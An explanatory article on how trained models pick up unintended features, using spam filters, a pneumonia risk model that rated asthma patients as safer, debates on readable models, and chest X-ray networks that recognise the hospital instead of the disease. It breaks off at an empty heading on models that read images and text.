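# How trained models come to rely on unintended features, and why it is hard to see what they rely on

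## Written rules and trained models

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting program is called a trained model. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a fitting procedure has adjusted until the program's outputs match the examples. Spam filters, chatbots and systems that check X-rays for disease are all trained models.

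Training examples specify the answers people want, but usually not how to reach them. A model may therefore reach them by using a property of the input that its designers never considered. Such models are often compared to Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic but was relying on involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on "spurious correlations", makes this comparison. It uses the term for links between non-essential features of the input, such as the background of a photograph, and the answer the model is trained to give.

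A *feature* is a property of the input, or a pattern inside the model that represents such a property, that can affect the output. An *intended feature* is one the designers meant the model to use, such as signs of disease in an X-ray. An *unintended feature* is one the model uses although the designers did not mean it to. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works well on test data that resembles the training data but fails when conditions change.

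### Two spam filters

Spam filtering is a convenient example for comparing written rules with trained models, because Graham (2002) tried both on the same mail. *A Plan for Spam* describes about six months he spent writing filters by hand. One simple rule, which flags any message containing the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. A reader can see at once what this rule does, and can guess that somebody wrote it because advertisements ask people to click on things. If it blocks a message from a friend, the programmer can change the one line responsible.

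The second filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. A program counted how often each word or code fragment occurred in each pile, and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing that fragment was spam. For a new message, the program took the fifteen fragments whose probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them:

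$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

Two fragments with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 would alone give a combined probability of 0.9997. Graham reports that this filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

The second filter gives a reader a long table of text fragments and numbers. One of the strongest entries was "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, which marked spam as reliably as any pornographic term. The table shows how strongly "ff0000" counts against a message but not why, because nobody had a reason in mind. The numbers also reflect one person's correspondence. Spam never mentioned the programming language Lisp, so that word worked almost like a password to the inbox, and one spam message got through because it happened to name several programming languages and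 contain a friend's surname.

*Spambase* (1999), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, shows the same thing on a larger scale. It holds 4,601 email messages, each reduced to 57 measurements, mostly word frequencies. Its documentation warns that the word "george" and the area code 650 indicate legitimate mail. The legitimate messages came from filed work and personal mail, and one of the dataset's four creators is George Forman. A filter that relies on "george" suits the people who supplied the mail, but the word is of little use in a stranger's inbox. The documentation advises anyone building a general filter to hide such words or to gather legitimate mail from a much wider range of people.

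### Parameters, loss and layers

The simplest trained filter for such data is a weighted sum. Let $x_1$ be the percentage of a message's words that are "george", $x_2$ the percentage that are "you", and so on. The filter computes a score

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + b$$

and treats the message as spam if the score is above zero. The weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and the constant $b$ are the parameters.

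Fitting the parameters requires a measure of error, called the *loss*. With $y = +1$ for spam and $y = -1$ for legitimate mail, a common choice is the log-loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$. A score of 3 on a spam message gives a loss of about 0.05, a score of 0 gives 0.69, and a score of −3, which is confidently wrong, gives 3.05. *Gradient descent* then lowers the average loss by repeatedly computing its slope with respect to each parameter and moving each parameter a small step downhill.

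Training gives "george" a negative weight without using the word's meaning. In Spambase, the word makes up 1.27% of the average legitimate message and 0.00% of the average spam message. If all parameters start at zero and the first training example is a legitimate message with that average share, the slope of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is ½ × 1.27, or about 0.64. A step of size 0.1 then moves the weight from 0 to about −0.064. Later legitimate messages that contain the word lower the weight further, and it rarely rises again because hardly any spam contains the word.

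A neural network stacks many such sums. Each *layer* takes a list of numbers $x$, computes weighted sums $Wx + b$, and applies a simple non-linear function to them, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each unit that produces one of the resulting numbers is a *neuron*, and the number it produces for a given input is its *activation*. The next layer takes these activations as its input. In the single-sum filter, every weight has a label (for example, $w_1$ belongs to "george"), but a weight in a network's second layer multiplies the activation of a first-layer neuron, and nobody assigned that neuron a meaning. It may not have a single clear meaning, as with a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats and cars.

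Current language models are *transformers*, a kind of network that splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists, partly through *attention*, which mixes in information from other tokens in proportions that depend on the text. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, it selects one, adds it to the text and runs again.

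### Why a test score leaves the rule open

To test a model on examples it was not fitted to, developers split their data at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model's parameters, and a test set, which they use only for evaluation. Because the split is random, both sets are samples from the same source. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., and the test *in-distribution*. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on further inputs from that source.

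But the score depends only on the model's answers. Two rules that give the same answer on every test example get the same score, even if they work very differently and would often disagree on other examples. Many such rules exist. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the fitting procedure finds.

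D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this worry on working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. The copies scored about equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs built to probe one particular property. This disagreement suggests that the training data did not force one particular defect on the model, because every copy should then have shown it.

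### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, made the problem small enough to take in at a glance. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star sat at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two groups without error:

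- the shape of the object;
- the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars;
- the location of the object.

The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. The researchers then placed stars and moons in other positions, and its performance fell to the level of random guessing because it had been classifying by location.

This second test is *out-of-distribution* (o.o.d.), meaning that its pictures differ systematically from the training data. Such a test can reveal that a model relies on a cue only if the test varies that cue. Moving the objects reveals a location rule but would miss a pixel-counting rule, while changing their size does the reverse. The result also depends on the network's design. This network had separate weights for each pixel, so it could use location directly. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position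 in a picture, so it could not have taken this shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, the second contains the rules that solve the training data, and the third contains those that also solve an i.i.d. test set. The innermost contains the intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. tests. For each of the three outer classes, the table gives an example of a rule that falls outside the next class in.

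| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Objects moved and resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | "Star" whenever any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting solution | A memorised list of training pictures | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Location, or number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended solution | Shape | Works | Works | Works |

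The second row is *overfitting*, the older and better-known failure of trained models. Large networks can overfit even when there is no pattern to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that image networks can fit completely random labels with zero training error. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting straight away, and more data from the same source tends to reduce it. Neither helps with the location rule, because the rule also works on new pictures with the same layout.

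Incorrect labels are a separate problem. If annotators had labeled a tenth of the moons as stars, a network that classified perfectly by shape would be marked wrong on those moons, and correcting the labels would fix this. In the star-and-moon data, the network classifies by location even though every label is correct.

### Defining a shortcut

Recent work has tried to put this in mathematical form. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, and write $y$ for the correct answer. Their two conditions amount to

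$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c, s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c, s) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c).$$

During training, the spurious feature $s$ adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides, but it adds none once the model is in use. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on $s$.

D'Amour and colleagues discuss a good example, a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors draw around lesions they judge to be cancerous. A doctor's judgment may rest on information missing from the photograph, so in the training data the ink would improve predictions even for a model that read the lesions perfectly. In use, the model would see lesions before any doctor had marked them.

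Tanaka and colleagues add their own example, in which the correct answers provably stay the same when the problems are changed. Their model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't affect how the algorithms perform, but it does change the model's input features. The model's R², a measure of predictive accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 on both, much worse than the first model on the original problems but better on the stretched ones.

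However, this definition leaves out the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the label there, so location adds no information once the shape is known, and the first condition fails. The network used location anyway. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that standard training can produce models that depend on a shortcut even when the intended feature completely determines the label. The formal definition therefore describes one important kind of shortcut, while the looser behavioural definition (good performance on similar data, poor performance under changed conditions) covers both kinds.

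Li and colleagues observe that the field still has no unified formal definition, and they take another approach, which does cover the stars and moons. They look at pairs of inputs on which two features conflict. A location rule gives different answers for two stars in positions that had belonged to different classes, although the correct answers are the same. It gives the same answer for a star and a moon in the same position, although the correct answers differ. From such pairs they compute a shortcut bias between 0 and 1, which is 1 for a pure location rule and 0 for a pure shape rule. Shape and location always go together in the training set, so it contains no such pairs and the measurement needs new pictures. Their definition is also very broad. They prove that, where a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it, so the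 bias is more useful as a measure of degree than as a yes-or-no test.

Under all of these definitions, someone has to say which feature is the core one, because it cannot be determined from the data. The star-and-moon training set would work equally well for the task "sort these pictures by position", and shape would then be the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the purpose is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the purpose is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's body is the spurious one.

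In practice, researchers use several criteria for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to spurious correlations. In 44% the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Many papers gave more than one reason, and only 4% used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. These objections don't always apply to the same correlations. For example, a correlation may hold in every new sample of patients from the same hospitals and still be dangerous to act on.

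## The pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as safer

Records of American pneumonia patients from the late 1980s contain a real correlation that would have been dangerous to act on. In the 1990s a research group used these records to study whether a trained model could help doctors decide which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Home treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable, but about 11% of the patients in the records died.

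*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main experiment. The researchers had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

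One of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules behind each prediction and chose the one with the higher total.

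Another learned rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This rule appears in neither of these two papers. It is reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original study. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a new model to the same 14,199 records and found the same pattern, so the account doesn't depend only on memory.

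Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients who had it straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model fitted to the records could learn the low death rate but not the reason for it.

The records covered only patients admitted to a hospital. To draw conclusions about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They stated this assumption openly, but it fails for patients with asthma. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent them home without the intensive care that had kept them alive. The test set could not reveal the problem because the asthma patients in it had also received that care, so the rule improved the test score. A trial that randomly assigned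 patients to home or hospital would have revealed it, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical in their 1997 paper.

### Why the team set the network aside

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum described above for spam, had an AUC of 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

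This gap probably overstates what the team gave up. It matches the scores of 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. That study used a different group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. Learned rules scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's score. On the 14,199 records, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

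Although the network predicted more accurately, the team chose not to use it on patients. Nobody had found the asthma rule among its roughly 600 weights, but the team inferred that the network had learned it because the rule learner had found the pattern in the same data. They knew several ways to repair this, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. As with the stars and moons, a test would reveal such a cue only if somebody thought to vary it.

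The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could change to zero or a positive number.

### An additive model with pairwise terms

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still open to inspection. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, it has the form

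$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

The left side is the log-odds of death, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ depends on one finding, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ on a pair of findings. Logistic regression requires every $f_j$ to be a straight line, but here it can take almost any shape. The fitting procedure first fits the single-finding terms, then searches for pairs that explain the remaining errors. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 terms in all.

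Each term can be drawn as a graph, with the finding along the bottom and its contribution to the log-odds up the side. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. To predict a patient's risk, the model adds the patient's value on each graph to a baseline. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the log-odds, so an 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of about −0.85, or a 30% risk, if the other terms add nothing.

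Pairwise terms appear as heat maps that use color instead of height to show risk. They are needed when one feature's effect on risk depends on another feature. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer, the model assigns the highest risk to the youngest.

The asthma graph has one value for "no" and one for "yes", and the value for "yes" is below zero, which means asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor can delete the graph, so that asthma contributes nothing, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The new value has to come from medical knowledge, because the records include no asthma patients treated at home. Removing the asthma column and retraining the model is different from deleting the graph, because retraining changes the other curves and could shift part of the misleading effect to a related finding such as wheezing.

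Caruana and colleagues compared their model's AUC with that of other methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The two black-box methods, random forests and boosted trees, combine many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single terms | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
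| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences are small, but the readable model did at least as well as the black boxes on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the larger task.

### Readable rules that nobody wrote

The asthma rule was readable, but no doctor had proposed it. A program had extracted it from data, just as the network had extracted its weights. Reading the rule showed the team what the model did, but they had to know how hospitals treat asthma to find out why.

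*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives another example, from criminal justice. A learned model predicts that three groups of released prisoners will be arrested again within two years: men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. An algorithm selected this rule from data, though it looks like a rule of thumb. By contrast, COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for the same purpose, was designed by experts without standard machine learning, but outsiders can't read it because the formula is a trade secret.

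### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should rest on readable models wherever possible. Readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but she argues that the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work in these settings.

Rudin's next premise is that adding an explanation to a black box is a poor substitute for using an interpretable model. By an explanation, Rudin mainly means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation can't match the original everywhere, or it could replace the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the imitation is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. The news organization ProPublica fitted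 a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that affected the output but doesn't show how the model used them.

Rudin adds that people are more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated, hidden models. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not realize that they have to consider it separately.

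The case depends heavily on a final premise, that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly. The short arrest rule above is also about as accurate as COMPAS.

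Rudin also argues more generally that if many varied models fit a dataset about equally well (its "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably readable. This is a plausible conjecture, not a guarantee, and finding the readable model can be a hard computational problem.

Recent results for tabular data mostly support the premise that readable models can be about as accurate as black boxes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, Microsoft's modern additive model, as comparable in accuracy to leading black-box methods. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), it scored 0.8430 at identifying heart disease from survey data, while four black-box models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best of the four took about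 19 minutes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that search for the smallest possible model take significantly longer to train.

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

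### Where readability runs out

A collection of readable rules can become hard to follow. The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, an expert system (a program built from rules that encode specialists' knowledge), to configure computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. It still worked satisfactorily, but it had become so difficult to modify that the company developed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON.

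Learned models have the same problem. The pneumonia rule sets contained between 90 and 427 rules that voted on each patient, so someone who had read the asthma rule still couldn't tell how the model would rate a particular patient with asthma. The additive model for hospital returns had over 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues suggest reading only the most important ones for each patient. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even individual pairwise plots in current additive models are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's models restrict each plot to a simple hump shape and come close to the accuracy of the unrestricted models on six datasets.

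Rudin's answer is to make size part of the training objective, by minimizing

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce training errors by at least one percentage point. This works well if a few rules are enough. But configuring computers may require thousands of rules, and then no penalty will produce a short list that works.

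Even with a readable model, people catch a bad rule only if they can recognize it as bad. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was medically absurd. The 2015 model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both, although it had readable models of its own. Other patterns remain unexplained, such as the jumps in the age curve at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and at 86, which might be an accident of the fitting. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, which may not be causal, so an expert can keep a harmful pattern or "correct" a real one by mistake.

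Language is the clearest limit to Rudin's claim about accuracy. The claim mainly concerns data with meaningful columns, with some early evidence from images, and text has no such columns. What a word contributes depends on the words around it and sometimes on a sentence several pages earlier, which a sum of single and pairwise terms can't capture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly describes additive models as still competitive on tables, especially small ones, and deep networks as generally best where data is plentiful. Nobody has built a readable model that writes or answers questions as well as current language models do. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an equally accurate readable alternative exists, so it would not cover these language models.

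## X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Unlike the pneumonia models of the 1990s, which used named findings such as age and asthma, a network that reads X-rays works from pixels. These carry traces of the machine and the hospital as well as signs of disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined how much such traces matter, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions.

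| Institution | X-rays | Labeled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate probably has two causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the program that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

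The researchers trained one convolutional network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data into training and test sets, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

### Scores inside and outside the training hospitals

The score was again the AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve". A network gives each X-ray a number, and X-rays above a chosen threshold count as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is how often the network gives a patient with pneumonia a higher number than a patient without, counting ties as half.

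| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop.

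In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The single-hospital networks scored about the same on images from their own hospitals, so the additional training data had hardly improved detection within either hospital. The pooled score was higher because it also depended on comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

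### A useful-looking score from the hospital alone

Some invented counts show how this can happen.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every patient at hospital A a higher number than every patient at hospital B. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. In 90 × 800 = 72,000 of these pairs, the sick patient is at A and the other at B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 10 × 200 = 2,000 pairs it ranks them the wrong way round. The remaining 26,000 pairs come from the same hospital and are ties. The AUC is therefore

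$$\frac{72{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 26{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.85.$$

Within either hospital, the same model scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Zech and colleagues calculated such a model's score across hospitals on their real test set and got 0.861.

### Varying the pneumonia rates

A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but cropping out the tokens would not have prevented it from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

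This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital. To test whether it did, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
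| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. This gain did not carry over to patients in Indiana. Scores there even seemed to fall, but there were so few cases that the evidence for a fall is weaker than the evidence that the gain didn't transfer.

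Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

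### Hip fractures in matched patients

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how well a model still scores once such cues stop being informative. Their model detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features could identify the make of scanner almost perfectly.

The researchers then matched each fracture image in the test set with an image without a fracture, from a patient who was as similar as possible in other respects. If most of the fracture images came from one scanner, so did most of the comparison images, so recognising the scanner no longer helped the model predict fractures.

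| How they chose the comparison images | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching patients only by age and sex, a common precaution, would have missed the problem entirely.

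However, this fracture detector was weak. The researchers summarized each X-ray with a network trained on everyday photographs, then compressed the summary to ten numbers and fitted the model to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the compression had probably discarded much of the detail needed to see a fracture. The researchers also retested a stronger model from an Australian group, which zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution and had trained on far more fractures. Although they had fewer variables to match on, it scored 0.99 with or without matching, so models do not inevitably rely on hospital cues.

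### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a dataset like the ones these groups had used. It combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific papers and websites, with more than 112,000 NIH images of patients without the disease.

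All the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. The researchers call this near "worst-case" confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Nobody could have rebalanced these data as Zech and colleagues did, since neither source contained both positive and negative images.

The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. To test whether it relied on the left-right markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for that image by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size usually did. The swap is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it changes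 the suspected cue and measures the effect.

DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent". The problem also depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the widely available COVIDx collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

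### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

In these studies, testing at another hospital exposed cues that differed between hospitals, but it can't expose a cue that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam passed through the body, at new hospitals too. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, part of a network's score at the new hospital comes from that link. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

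Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in an X-ray usually means that somebody has already diagnosed it. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks on one hospital's images to detect collapsed lungs, then tested them on images from that hospital and from the NIH.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC, same hospital | AUC, NIH |
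|---|---|---|
| All have a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None has a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The drain helped the network at both hospitals, so the 0.81 alone could mislead a developer into thinking that the network had transferred well. The patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet.

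A model's score can also drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The patients may be sicker, or the hospital may label its images differently. Cleaner labels can even raise the score. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabeled the Spanish images, counting only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, which made a shortcut the more likely explanation.

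Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) did this and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The scores showed no such signs for photographs of the eye, but a network can still use the wrong feature within the correct region.

### Two attempts to remove a cue

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) showed that a change in training can reduce a model's reliance on a known cue. They selected training data in which every patient with heart failure was older than about 63 and every patient without it was younger. A network trained on this data in the standard way scored only 0.66 on test data in which age and heart failure were unrelated, because it had largely learned to recognise age.

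As an alternative, they first trained the whole network to detect pneumonia, using data in which pneumonia was not linked to age. Then they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to detect heart failure. The last layer can reweight existing features but can't create new ones. Because age had been little help in detecting pneumonia, the frozen features contained less information about age. The score rose to 0.84.

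The test set had only 111 patients, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.77 for the standard network and 0.73 to 0.92 for the alternative). The alternative was also trained on two large public X-ray collections that weren't used for the standard network, which may explain part of the gain. But networks trained on those collections without the pneumonia step did worse, so the step seems to help. It requires a related task whose data don't contain the unwanted link, so someone has to know which link to avoid.

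*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) describes networks trained to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Knees contain no medical sign of eating beans, so the networks must have used something indirect. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network could name the clinical center from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. If diets differ between centers, a network could predict diet better than guessing by recognizing the center.

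The team had little success removing such cues. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a network that could no longer use one cue would start using another that it had previously ignored. If the target had been a plausible disease, an AUC of 0.73 might have been mistaken for a discovery.

### Models that read images and text

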